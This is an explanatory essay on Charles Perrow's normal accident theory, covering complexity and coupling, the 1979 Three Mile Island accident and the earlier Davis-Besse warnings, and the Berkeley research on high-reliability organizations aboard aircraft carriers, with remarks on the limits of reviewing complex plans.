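# Normal accident theory and the limits of reviewing complex plans

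## What the theory claims and the terms it uses

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technological systems have serious accidents even when everyone involved tries hard to avoid them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its main text is his *Normal Accidents* (1999), first published in 1984. Perrow traced such accidents to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a system with both, he argued, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone can stop it. If he is right, there is a limit to what anyone can learn by examining such a system, or a plan for one, before it runs. That limit matters to engineers who certify aircraft, regulators who license reactors, and anyone who must approve the work of an AI planner,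 meaning an AI system that produces a multi-step plan for people or machines to carry out.

### Complexity and coupling

A linear interaction between two parts follows the expected order of work, or is at least easy to see. If one station on an assembly line stops, the next runs out of work and everyone can see why. A complex interaction follows a sequence that nobody planned, or one that the designers intended but the operators rarely meet, and it is hard to see or understand at the time. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in such ways. This doesn't depend on the system's size or technical sophistication. Perrow counts building fighter aircraft as linear and running a university as complex.

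In one of his cases, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo and the engines had no working connection and were merely close together.

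Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists several marks of complexity, starting with unrelated parts that are close together. Others are feedback loops, controls that affect one another, instruments that measure the important quantity only indirectly, and processes that people do not fully understand. He also lists common-mode connections, where several parts depend on one shared component. Such a connection allows a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes supposedly independent parts or checks fail together.

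Tight coupling means a system has little slack, such as spare time, stock, capacity or alternative routes, to absorb a fault. A change in one part therefore quickly affects others. The steps of a tightly coupled process cannot be delayed and must follow a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. The only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in beforehand, whereas people running a loosely coupled process can often improvise them.

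Perrow's everyday example is a missed job interview. The applicant's glass coffee pot cracks on the stove, making coffee another way takes time, and in the rush the applicant locks the car and house keys inside. A friend has borrowed the spare key, the neighbour's car has a broken generator, and a labour dispute has stopped the buses, so there are no free taxis. Each fault is ordinary and each had a backup, but the dispute removed two backups at once, and nobody would have thought to connect the coffee with the loaned key. The coupling is partly due to the fixed interview time, since an employer willing to wait until the afternoon would have provided the missing slack.

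Perrow set the two properties against each other in a chart with four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, mining, research and development firms |

A dam is tightly coupled because one failing component brings down others, but people can understand what is happening even when they cannot stop it. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and workers can usually pause the line. Universities constantly produce unexpected interactions, and value them, but a substitute can teach a class and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. Nuclear plants are extreme in both respects, with hidden interactions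 and a process that operators cannot delay.

Systems differ by degree on both axes. Most interactions in any system are linear. According to a review of *Normal Accidents* for an Ohio University course, perhaps 90 per cent are linear in the vulnerable systems, compared with 99 per cent in the others. Perrow placed systems on the chart using his own judgement, and critics complain that the two terms are too vague to test.

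Systems can also move from one cell to another. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and fixed lanes kept aircraft apart. Other systems can become more tightly coupled within minutes. *Organisational Accidents and Resilient Organisations*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of the 2004 blow-out at the Snorre A oil platform. The people who planned the well operation did not think it especially complex or dangerous. Once gas was rising through the sea, the crew needed the main power supply to pump heavy drilling mud into the well, but they had shut it down for fear of igniting the gas. A supply ship could not bring more mud because it too might have ignited the gas. A reviewer who judged the operation on an ordinary day would have missed how complex and tightly coupled it could become.

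### Incidents, accidents and system accidents

Perrow divides a system into four levels to describe how far a failure has spread. In a nuclear plant, a valve is a part. A steam generator, a collection of parts with one function, is a unit. The secondary cooling system, with its steam generator, pumps and piping, is a subsystem, and the whole plant is the system. Disruption that stays within a part or a unit is an incident, even if operators have to shut the plant down as a precaution. Disruption that damages a subsystem or the whole system is an accident.

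Perrow classifies accidents by how the failures connect. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an anticipated path. In a system accident, his other name for a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Neither the number of failures nor the size of the disaster determines the type. For example, Perrow classes the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a component failure accident, even though part of the core melted after a piece of zirconium that the builders had added as a safety device broke loose and blocked the coolant.

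Perrow estimated that system accidents are a small minority of reported events. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year when he wrote. He took roughly 90 per cent of these to be incidents and the rest to be accidents, and he thought 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 a year, very few of which hurt anyone. These estimates depend on judgements about what somebody had anticipated.

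Perrow's definition requires something to fail. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that parts working exactly as their designers intended can also cause an accident if they interact unsafely. The broader term "interaction failure" covers both kinds of accident. It means a failure that arises from how parts affect one another and that no single part's behaviour would have caused alone.

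### The argument for inevitability

Perrow's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Every system that people design, build and run will have failures, whether in its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment.
2. Builders therefore add safeguards such as alarms and redundancy (extra parts, people or checks, so that one can fail without the whole failing). These protect against the failures that the builders anticipated.
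3. In an interactively complex system, two or more failures will occasionally interact in a way that no designer, procedure or training anticipated. The interaction can defeat the safeguards and leave operators unable to tell what is wrong.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads faster than operators can understand it, and there is little slack to absorb it.
5. More care and more safeguards make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out, because the two properties belong to the system and many safeguards add complexity of their own.
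6. So a system with both properties will, if it runs for long enough, have a system accident.

The first premise, which is easy to overlook, supplies the triggering failure. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on the book, points out that a system's properties cannot produce an event unless some failure sets it off.

Premise 5 is easier to dispute. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also replace hazardous materials, simplify the system, or decouple its parts. Perrow himself recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs, so the disagreement is partly about how often they are available at an acceptable cost. His conclusion applies to a system while it remains complex and tightly coupled.

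"Normal" describes the kind of system and is, in Perrow's words, "not a statement of frequency". He compares it with death, which is normal although each person dies only once. An accident can be both rare and inevitable because the chance of having had at least one grows with time. If the chance of a system accident in any year is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* increases. To take an illustrative figure, if *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 10 per cent over a century of operation and 63 per cent over a thousand years, whether one plant runs for all thousand years or a hundred plants run for ten years each.

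The result depends on *p* staying above some fixed positive value. If the risk began at one in a thousand and halved every year, the total chance of an accident would never exceed two in a thousand. Perrow accepts that many industries probably started out complex and tightly coupled and became safer with experience.

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations reply that some organizations run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the number of opportunities for accidents would suggest. These researchers credit training, redundancy, learning from mistakes and a shared commitment to safety. One of them, Karlene Roberts, proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

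### Three meanings of "unforeseeable"

Premise 3 depends on nobody having anticipated the interaction. That can be true in more than one sense, and the remedies differ.

Some interactions are impossible to foresee because the knowledge needed to predict them does not yet exist. The earthquakes around Denver in the 1960s, in an area that had not had one for about eighty years, come close to being an example. The US Army had been forcing contaminated water into a well two miles deep, and the pressure let old rock faults slip. A specialist might still have guessed that this could happen, since thousands of small tremors had followed the filling of Lake Mead in the 1930s.

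Other interactions would take too long to find in advance. An engineer could work out any one of them if somebody pointed to it, but there are too many candidates to check. SINTEF describes the standard method, in which an analyst takes one component at a time and asks how it could fail. This catches a fair share of component failures but misses combinations, whose number grows very quickly. A system of 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failed components, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion sets of four. At one minute each, the triples alone would take a single analyst 316 years working without a break, even ignoring the order and timing of the failures. Faster analysis can cover more combinations, but only of components and failures that somebody has thought to list.

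Other accidents happen even though somebody foresaw them. In 2000, two trains collided at Åsta in Norway, on a single-track line without automatic train control. Railway staff knew that drivers sometimes pass a red signal. A similar collision had happened at Tretten in 1975, and several people had warned of another.

Perrow excludes such cases from his theory, but they are hard to identify soon after an accident. In a 2011 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described the Fukushima nuclear disaster as the kind of cascading failure that normal accidents produce. He reversed this view in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) because the plant's owner had since admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He now attributed the disaster to management failures, which complexity and coupling had only aided.

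More analysis before approval would have done little for Åsta, because the warnings already existed and somebody needed the duty and the power to act on them. More analysis does help with interactions that are hard to find, though each one takes more effort to find than the last. Where the knowledge does not exist at all, the remaining protection is a design that tolerates surprises. Dulac and colleagues make the related point that ships can be given lifeboats without anyone predicting every cause of sinking.

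### What a review can settle

A reviewer needs to find only one real flaw to show that a plan is flawed as it stands. A clean review, meaning one that finds no serious flaw, does not show that the plan is sound, because soundness depends on every combination of events the plan could meet, and the reviewer has examined only some of them.

A clean review is still evidence, but its weight depends on how likely the review was to catch the kind of flaw in question. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in five contains a serious flaw. If these flaws lie in single components and the review catches nine in ten of them, a clean result cuts the chance of a flaw from 20 per cent to about 2. If they lie in interactions and the review catches only one in ten, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. This difference is why a careful, honest review can reassure people far more than it should.

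Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic gas release sent about a hundred people to hospital. The inspectors then returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Perrow uses the case to show how hindsight biases investigations, but it may also show that the first inspection was poor. Either way, the favourable verdict had not established that the plant was safe.

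Accident-free years are similarly weak evidence. Perrow's explanation for why there had not been more accidents like Three Mile Island was that large reactors had not been running long enough. The article *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies the assumption behind such answers, which is that a past record without a normal accident never rules out a future one. The assumption is logically sound, but it protects the theory from the evidence that would otherwise count most against it.

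## Three Mile Island, 1979: the accident the theory was built on

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was running at 97 per cent of full power when the pumps supplying water to its steam generators stopped just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A nuclear plant should recover quickly from that fault, but three hours later much of the core was above the water and part of it was melting. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had given no thought to industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate this one. His theory began as an explanation of this accident, so a poor fit here would count heavily against it.

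### How the reactor is cooled

A pressurized-water reactor has two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, pumps push water through the core, where it picks up heat, and then through the steam generators, where it passes the heat to the secondary loop. High pressure keeps the primary water liquid far above its ordinary boiling point. The water in the secondary loop boils, and the steam drives the turbine and then condenses. The condensed water passes through polishers, which remove dissolved minerals, and feedwater pumps return it to the steam generators.

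The reactor still needs cooling after it is shut down. Control rods drop into the core and stop the fission almost at once, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of what the reactor produced before shutdown. That heat is enough to wreck the fuel if the water around it boils away.

Operators control the pressure in the primary loop with the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. The steam absorbs pressure shocks. If water fills the whole tank, which operators call "going solid", a shock can break pipes. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high. If it sticks open, operators can close a second valve on the same line, the block valve.

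Unit 2 had no gauge for the water level in the core, so the crew used the level in the pressurizer to judge whether the primary loop held enough water. This works for most leaks, because the level and the pressure fall together, but not for a leak at the top of the pressurizer. Steam escapes there, the pressure drops, and the water in the hot core begins to boil. The steam from the core pushes water out of the core and up into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer level rises while the loop is losing water.

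### The first hours at Unit 2

Maintenance workers had been using air and water to clear clogged resin from one of the polishers. Some water probably leaked through a faulty valve into the air lines that operate the polishers' valves, and those valves closed. The feedwater pumps stopped at 36 seconds past four, and the turbine shut down within two seconds. The primary water could no longer lose its heat, so it grew hotter and expanded, and the relief valve opened as it should. The control rods dropped eight seconds into the accident. So far, the crew had correctly recognized a turbine shutdown followed by a reactor shutdown, which they had trained for.

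Three emergency feedwater pumps then started automatically. An operator checked at 14 seconds and saw they were running. But a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Workers had closed both valves for a routine test two days before, and investigators never established whether anyone had reopened them. Two lights on the panel showed the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hung over one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. The operators had little reason to suspect these valves, which were supposed to be open except during that one test. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator, Craig Faust, found the closed valves and opened them.

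The relief valve should have shut after 13 seconds, when the pressure had come back down, but it stuck and stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that opened it. The utility had installed the light after the same valve failed earlier in the unit's short life. Before then the operators had no easy way to tell the valve's position, so they trusted the light because it seemed an improvement.

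Two minutes into the accident, the pressure in the primary loop fell sharply and two high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system, began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level in the pressurizer was already rising and continued to rise. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, the other control room operator, shut one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. This decision turned a minor problem into a disaster, since the core would have stayed covered if the pumps had stayed on. Frederick told investigators that the rising level had convinced him the injection was excessive and the system was about to go solid, which his instructors had taught him to prevent. The investigators thought he should have recognized a leak from the falling pressure and steady temperature. One reading pointed to too much water and others pointed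 to too little, and he had been trained to give priority to the first.

A minute later, steam forming in the core was pushing the water level even higher, so the crew began draining water from the loop. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Faust said afterwards that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave them no useful information.

There were signs that the valve was open, but the crew had ordinary explanations for them. The relief valve's drain pipe was at about 230°F, by the shift supervisor's recollection, and an emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe normally ran at close to 200°F, and the supervisor attributed the rest to the valve's brief opening at the start. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, which would have been harder to explain away, but the computer printout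 was running an hour or more late. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the sump of the containment building. The operators did not know where it came from, and they switched off the sump pumps to avoid sending possibly radioactive water outside. Soon after five, the large pumps that circulate the primary water began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. To prevent damage, the crew followed their training and turned off two of the pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

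Somebody closed the block valve at 6:22, but it's still unclear who thought of it. The reactor manufacturer's representative had asked about the valve during a conference call shortly after six. Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to try. By then a third of the coolant was gone. Nobody turned the injection pumps back up for almost another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core may have been uncovered. The fuel's metal casing reacted with steam to make hydrogen, some of which exploded in the containment building that afternoon. The operators saw a spike on a pressure gauge and, as one of them testified, more or less wrote it off as a faulty instrument.

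### Several small failures

Perrow published his first account, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, in 1981. Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, had told a press conference that one valve had failed, that the plant had the means to deal with it, and that the operators had not followed procedure. This explanation described what Perrow calls a "discrete" accident, in which one thing goes wrong and the system copes or somebody fixes it. He thought owners preferred that label because it kept suspicion off the system itself.

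Perrow identifies four features of a normal accident: signals that look like warnings only in retrospect, several failures of design and equipment, operator errors that nobody would call errors until they understood the accident, and "negative synergy", meaning that the faults together do far more damage than they could have done separately. In *Normal Accidents* he counts four failures in the first thirteen seconds: the loss of feedwater, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. He holds that the operators could not reasonably have known about any of them. That is generous for the emergency valves, because a tag covered only one of their two indicator lights.

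Each equipment failure had a backup: emergency feedwater for the main feedwater, the block valve for the relief valve, and the injection pumps for any loss of coolant. All three backups worked or needed only the turn of a switch, but the crew did not correctly understand which one they needed. This is why Perrow emphasizes understanding. Operators who face contradictory readings settle on a familiar explanation and discount whatever does not fit it. At Unit 2 they had good reason to discount readings, because some of the instruments were faulty.

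The plant also fits Perrow's two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, well. The crew had to infer the state of the core from a tank some distance away. The waste plumbing was so intricate that the operators sent water to the wrong tank, and scientists on the President's Commission, which investigated the accident, could not trace parts of it on the chart. The plant was tightly coupled because, as Perrow points out, the steam generators in a Babcock & Wilcox plant could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 minutes in other makers' designs. The company told the inquiry that its design had advantages in other kinds of accident. The design also let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved money but relied on the relief valve to absorb the surge in pressure. Some of the coupling was therefore a commercial choice, which the company was able to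 undo after the accident by having the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

Perrow argues that training could not have covered the accident because the industry trained operators only for "design-based" accidents, which generally have one major cause. Accidents with several causes are too numerous to rehearse.

The President's Commission named inappropriate action by the plant's operators as the major cause, but also faulted nearly everyone else. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), attributed the operators' mistakes to poor equipment design, information presentation, procedures, and training. Perrow went further, writing in his book, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) identifies this line as the gist of his account.

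### The same fault at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, lost its feedwater. Babcock & Wilcox had built that reactor too. The relief valve opened and stuck, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut the high-pressure injection. They then worked out that the valve was open and closed off the line before the core was damaged. The plant was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, which helped because there was far less heat to remove.

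Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, tells the story in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. By his account, the events at the two plants were practically identical for the first twenty minutes. None of the five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse objected to cutting the injection. Including those at Three Mile Island, about a dozen trained operators made the same choice and believed it was right.

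According to Derivan, the company's training was correct for leaks from the water-filled parts of the system but wrong for leaks from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer. The company had never properly analysed the second kind. It taught the rule against going solid so strictly that a trainee who broke it would fail the certification exam. Derivan compares this to a driving simulator that rewards learners for steering the wrong way on ice because its builders do not understand skids either. If that comparison is fair, the procedures, the simulator and the exam all depended on the same false belief, so they were not independent checks on one another. That would make this a common-mode failure in the training as well as in the control room.

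Derivan made the same decision and so has an interest in the matter, and the further claim that the official investigators understood all this and chose to leave it out is speculation. But a memo from inside the company supports the main point. On 1 November 1977 Kelly, an engineer the company had sent to investigate Davis-Besse, wrote to colleagues that the operators there had stopped the injection without regard to the pressure in the primary loop. Kelly suggested new guidelines and asked for their thoughts. Nine days later another engineer, Walters, replied that the operators had acted correctly given their training. Walters wrote that he and the training department both assumed pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak, although at Davis-Besse they had just moved in opposite directions.

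Kelly's superior, Dunn, took up the issue, and another memo reached the customer service division. According to Perrow, Karrasch, the manager who received it, said he gave it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. The engineers kept telephoning but got no answer for months. Meanwhile, the training department assured them that it already taught operators not to cut the injection during a leak. When Walters finally met Karrasch at a water cooler and asked about the memo, Karrasch said something like it was okay, there was no problem, and hurried off to a meeting. Walters wondered whether he meant there was no problem with going solid or no problem with uncovering the core, but did not pursue it. Nearly seventeen months after Kelly's first memo, the crew at Three Mile Island cut the injection. The company then quickly sent the warning to every plant with the same equipment.

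A second warning came from outside Babcock & Wilcox. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was considering buying one of the company's reactors, worked out on paper how a leak could raise the reading in the pressurizer while the core lost water. He also described how operators afraid of going solid might then cut the injection and damage the core. The NRC received his analysis in November 1977 and acknowledged the problem, but did not pass the analysis on. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

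Relief valves of this kind had already failed at least eleven times at other plants. Water had leaked into the polishers' air lines at Unit 2 at least twice before, and the utility had tried to fix the problem without success.

### Management failure or normal accident?

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins re-examined the model case for Perrow's theory. He concluded that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures readily explain it. A rival approach attributes major accidents to such failures, above all failures to pass on information. Hopkins notes that researchers have applied this approach successfully to a wide variety of disasters, while Perrow's theory seems to apply to rather few.

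Hopkins also suggests that the theory appeals because it takes the blame off front-line operators, as Perrow wanted, but that explaining the accident by management failures does this just as well. This seems right, and it removes one reason for preferring Perrow's account. Someone can accept everything Derivan writes about the operators' training and still hold that the company and the regulator should have prevented the accident.

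The memos are the main evidence for this argument. Perrow's definition of a system accident requires an interaction that nobody anticipated. Michelson had anticipated this one, and Kelly and Dunn had seen it happen and understood the danger. If Babcock & Wilcox had sent its warning in early 1978, a crew at Unit 2 who followed it would have left the pumps on, and the stuck valve would have been a minor event.

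Perrow knew about the memos and discussed them at length twenty years before Hopkins wrote. When the President's Commission diagnosed a failure in communication, he compared the phrase to phlogiston, the imaginary substance chemists once used to explain burning, because he thought it named what had happened but explained very little. He argued that the memos stand out in hindsight because everyone knows which accident followed. At the time they were among a great many others, most of which concerned things that never happened.

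To support this, he noted that utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and that it had no workable system for analysing them. At that rate, some 3,000 would have arrived between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. Karrasch insisted that communication had not failed and that the memo had been a lower priority than the work new NRC safety standards had forced on the division. Perrow believed him. He thought that everyone at the company had done their job and that the priority was wrong only in retrospect.

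The right advice wasn't obvious either, and a manager who acted on Kelly's memo immediately might have replaced one hazard with another. Some of the company's experts delayed the memo because they feared that leaving the injection on would make the system go solid, which was a real danger. A crew also has to decide about the injection before it can know what kind of leak it has. Several months after the accident, operators at another plant followed the new instructions and found them dangerous, and the instructions went back to something closer to the old ones.

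Perrow doubts that faster communication would have solved the problem. A single plant is tightly coupled, but the industry's plants, manufacturers, laboratories and regulators are only loosely connected. This looseness protects each of them from constant disturbance but also weakens warnings. He argues that if every organization received every alarming report from the others, they would all be overwhelmed.

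This reply works well against the claim that the NRC should have spotted the danger in its pile of event reports, but it is much weaker for the memos. Kelly, Dunn and Michelson had already picked out one operator action and said what it could lead to, and the engineers at the company kept asking for a decision. To show that these warnings were lost in noise, Perrow would need to show that the company's own staff had raised many others that were equally specific and serious, and had pressed them as persistently. He lists the division's competing work but does not count any such warnings. He also writes that the warning of an unimaginable event "cannot be seen, because it cannot be believed". Walters's reply is a good example of this, since he read a report of strange behaviour and assumed the behaviour was normal, but Dunn read the report and believed it.

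### Which meaning of "unforeseeable" survives

The physics behind the accident was already understood. Water boils when its pressure falls far enough, and Michelson predicted what the pressurizer would do using only ordinary engineering analysis. At most, the people who wrote the training material lacked knowledge that others in their industry had.

It is more plausible that the interaction was too hard to find because there were too many candidates to check. This seems fair up to September 1977, when nobody at the company had properly examined a leak at the top of the pressurizer, one of a great many things they might have examined. It no longer holds after Davis-Besse, because the company could tell from the incident there where to look. By March 1979, people had foreseen the interaction that uncovered the core, but the organizations with the power to act had not done so. In that respect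 the accident resembles the collision at Åsta.

Perrow could correctly answer that nobody had foreseen the polisher leak, the closed emergency valves, the maintenance tag, the stuck relief valve and the late printout all happening on one morning. Described in that much detail, the accident was "too hard to find". But almost any accident is unforeseen if it is described in enough detail, and preventing this one did not require foreseeing every detail. According to the investigation, the closed emergency valves confused the crew for eight minutes but had no significant effect on the outcome. An instruction to keep the injection running while the pressure was low would have protected the core whatever had stopped the feedwater. The definition can also be too broad. If "nobody anticipated it" means only that the crew on duty had not, many accidents caused by poor training would count as normal.

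Perrow's description of the control room is more convincing than his claim about prevention. The crew at Unit 2 made their most important decision about four and a half minutes after the first fault, and their main evidence about the core was a water-level reading that rose as the water drained away. The superintendent of technical support, who arrived 45 minutes into the accident, had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low. The block valve stayed open for more than an hour and a half after he arrived.

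## Aircraft carriers: the case for high-reliability organizations

The main reply to Perrow came from three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley: Todd La Porte, a political scientist; Karlene Roberts, an organizational psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, who worked on energy and resources. In the mid-1980s they began studying what they came to call high-reliability organizations. Perrow had started from a disaster and asked what made it possible, whereas they looked at places where his theory led them to expect disasters and asked why there were so few. Their best-known case is flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, which Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* as the most extreme activity they studied.

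### The fieldwork

The group chose the carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. In the 1987 article, the third case is the utility's management of its power grid. Roberts instead names the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later look back at the project. The difference matters for the argument with Perrow because he put nuclear plants among the most complex systems but power grids among the linear ones.

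Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, since a researcher has to know roughly what is going on before writing the questions. So the group followed two carriers at sea, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third, the Theodore Roosevelt.

This gave them a close description of how carriers work, but no comparison with a carrier that had many accidents. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still picks organizations because they seem reliable or ought to be. The habits the group admired might be just as common on ships with worse records.

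### Work on the flight deck

One senior officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport on a busy day, shrunk to a single short runway that rocks from side to side. Planes take off and land at the same time and at half the usual interval, and crews refuel them with the engines running. The staff are 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aircraft up close.

Deck space is so tight that where the crew parks one aircraft limits what it can do with the others. Bad parking can lock the deck, so that no aircraft can move. One of the researchers tried parking aircraft on the scale model the ship's aircraft handlers use, and locked the deck so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push a plane into the sea.

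Almost the whole crew of a carrier turns over every forty months or so, and half the officers leave each year. The Navy trains its officers as generalists, so many arrive new to the job as well as to the ship. At any moment nearly everyone aboard is both teaching and learning. Rochlin and colleagues found three ways the crew retains its knowledge. Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted sailors, spend long careers in one speciality and move between similar ships. Many officers and some of the crew have served on other carriers. People also leave a few at a time, so somebody is always there to teach the newcomers.

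The researchers even credit crew turnover with making carriers more reliable, because newcomers question procedures and nobody has time to become complacent. This claim is harder to accept, because they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison and they also report that the Navy often loses individual improvements before anyone can consolidate them.

Before each deployment, the crew trains at sea for a long period called the workup. It spends many weeks handling aircraft one at a time, then gradually raises the number on deck until it can manage launches and landings in tight sequence. On one carrier that the group followed, the Navy cut the workup by two weeks to save money, and the ship had to finish its training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. The crew got through, helped by referees who adapted the evaluation, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment,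 and morale suffered. This is the nearest thing in the study to an experiment. It involves one ship and the observers' own judgement of risk, and the crew faced a harder exercise as well as having less practice, but the result fits the researchers' view that practice accounted for much of the crew's reliability.

Things happen on the flight deck too fast for anyone to ask permission, so even the lowest-ranked sailor there has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors may question the sailor's judgement afterwards, but they do not punish a mistaken halt, and they often praise a correct one in public.

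The group's most precise evidence concerns the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft by a hook on its tail. Four engines below deck control the cables, and sailors must set each engine for the speed and weight of the incoming plane. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook out, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, people at two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the Enterprise, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Veterans estimated that crews across the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. From this the researchers estimated a rate of about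 one serious error per million settings, or one per 250,000 landings.

The estimate relies on memory because the Navy did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time. But the checks look independent, since only an error in the ship's control tower could make all four teams wrong at once. Dulac and colleagues describe a contrasting case, in which an airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

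A wrong setting is also a familiar fault, and everyone on the ship can predict its consequences. In Perrow's terms, it would lead to a component failure accident. He never denied that redundancy works against anticipated failures, so the study's most impressive number is weak evidence about the accidents his theory concerns.

### Central control or local discretion

Perrow had argued that no organization could run a complex and tightly coupled system well, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control. People must carry out prescribed responses immediately and without question, because there is no time for debate and one person's improvisation can upset steps elsewhere. But in a complex system the prescribed response may be wrong, since nobody foresaw the interaction, and the people closest to the equipment need the discretion to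 investigate and act. At Three Mile Island, the crew gave the prescribed response and it was wrong. A dam can be run with central control and a university with local discretion, but a nuclear plant needs both at once.

The Berkeley group replied that carriers switch between centralized and decentralized decision-making. As Roberts summarizes it, decisions follow the hierarchy in routine operations, but at busy times and in emergencies they move to the people with the most expertise, whatever their rank. Senior managers watch and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. One senior officer described the different structures as "overlays" on the formal organization, and many officers change roles repeatedly in an active day. Karl Weick, an organizational theorist who soon joined the project, added that shared training can make local decisions consistent without orders from the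 centre, because everyone has absorbed the same responses.

Switching between central control and local discretion works if a system needs them at different times. Perrow's hard case is a crew that must act within minutes without knowing what is wrong. Shared training may not help such a crew, because about a dozen trained operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same wrong choice.

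Dulac and colleagues point out that the junior sailor only has the authority to abort a landing. The conditions for aborting are fairly simple, and it is usually safe because the pilot can try again or fly somewhere else. The operators at Three Mile Island had no equivalent, because turning down the injection pumps was the dangerous choice. Letting everyone stop an operation is a good rule if it can be stopped safely, but such an operation already has some of the slack that Perrow's most dangerous systems lack.

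### Five processes

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld combined the case studies into a general account. According to The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, earlier work had listed the conditions found in reliable organizations, while they described what people in them do from moment to moment. They named five processes that together produce what they called collective mindfulness, a state in which people notice small details and can act on them. Of the examples below, the lost tool comes from the 1999 paper and the others from the 1987 fieldwork.

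- Preoccupation with failure: people treat any lapse as a possible sign of trouble in the whole system, and distrust a run of success. A sailor reported losing a tool, which could have wrecked a jet engine. The report grounded all the aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation.
- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: people keep several views of a problem open. Young officers arrive with new ideas, old chiefs defend what has worked, and even standard procedures come up for argument.
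- Sensitivity to operations: people pay attention to what is happening now, beyond their own task. During a landing almost everyone involved is talking on one of several channels. Experienced sailors hardly follow the words, but react almost instantly to anything that breaks the routine.
- Commitment to resilience: people expect some surprises to get through, and prepare to contain them. No one place on the ship can replace the Combat Direction Center, from which officers direct the fighting, but each of its tasks has a backup somewhere on the carrier or on other ships and aircraft in the group.
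- Deference to expertise: decisions go to whoever knows most. An officer outranks the chief petty officers but has to learn the details of the job from them.

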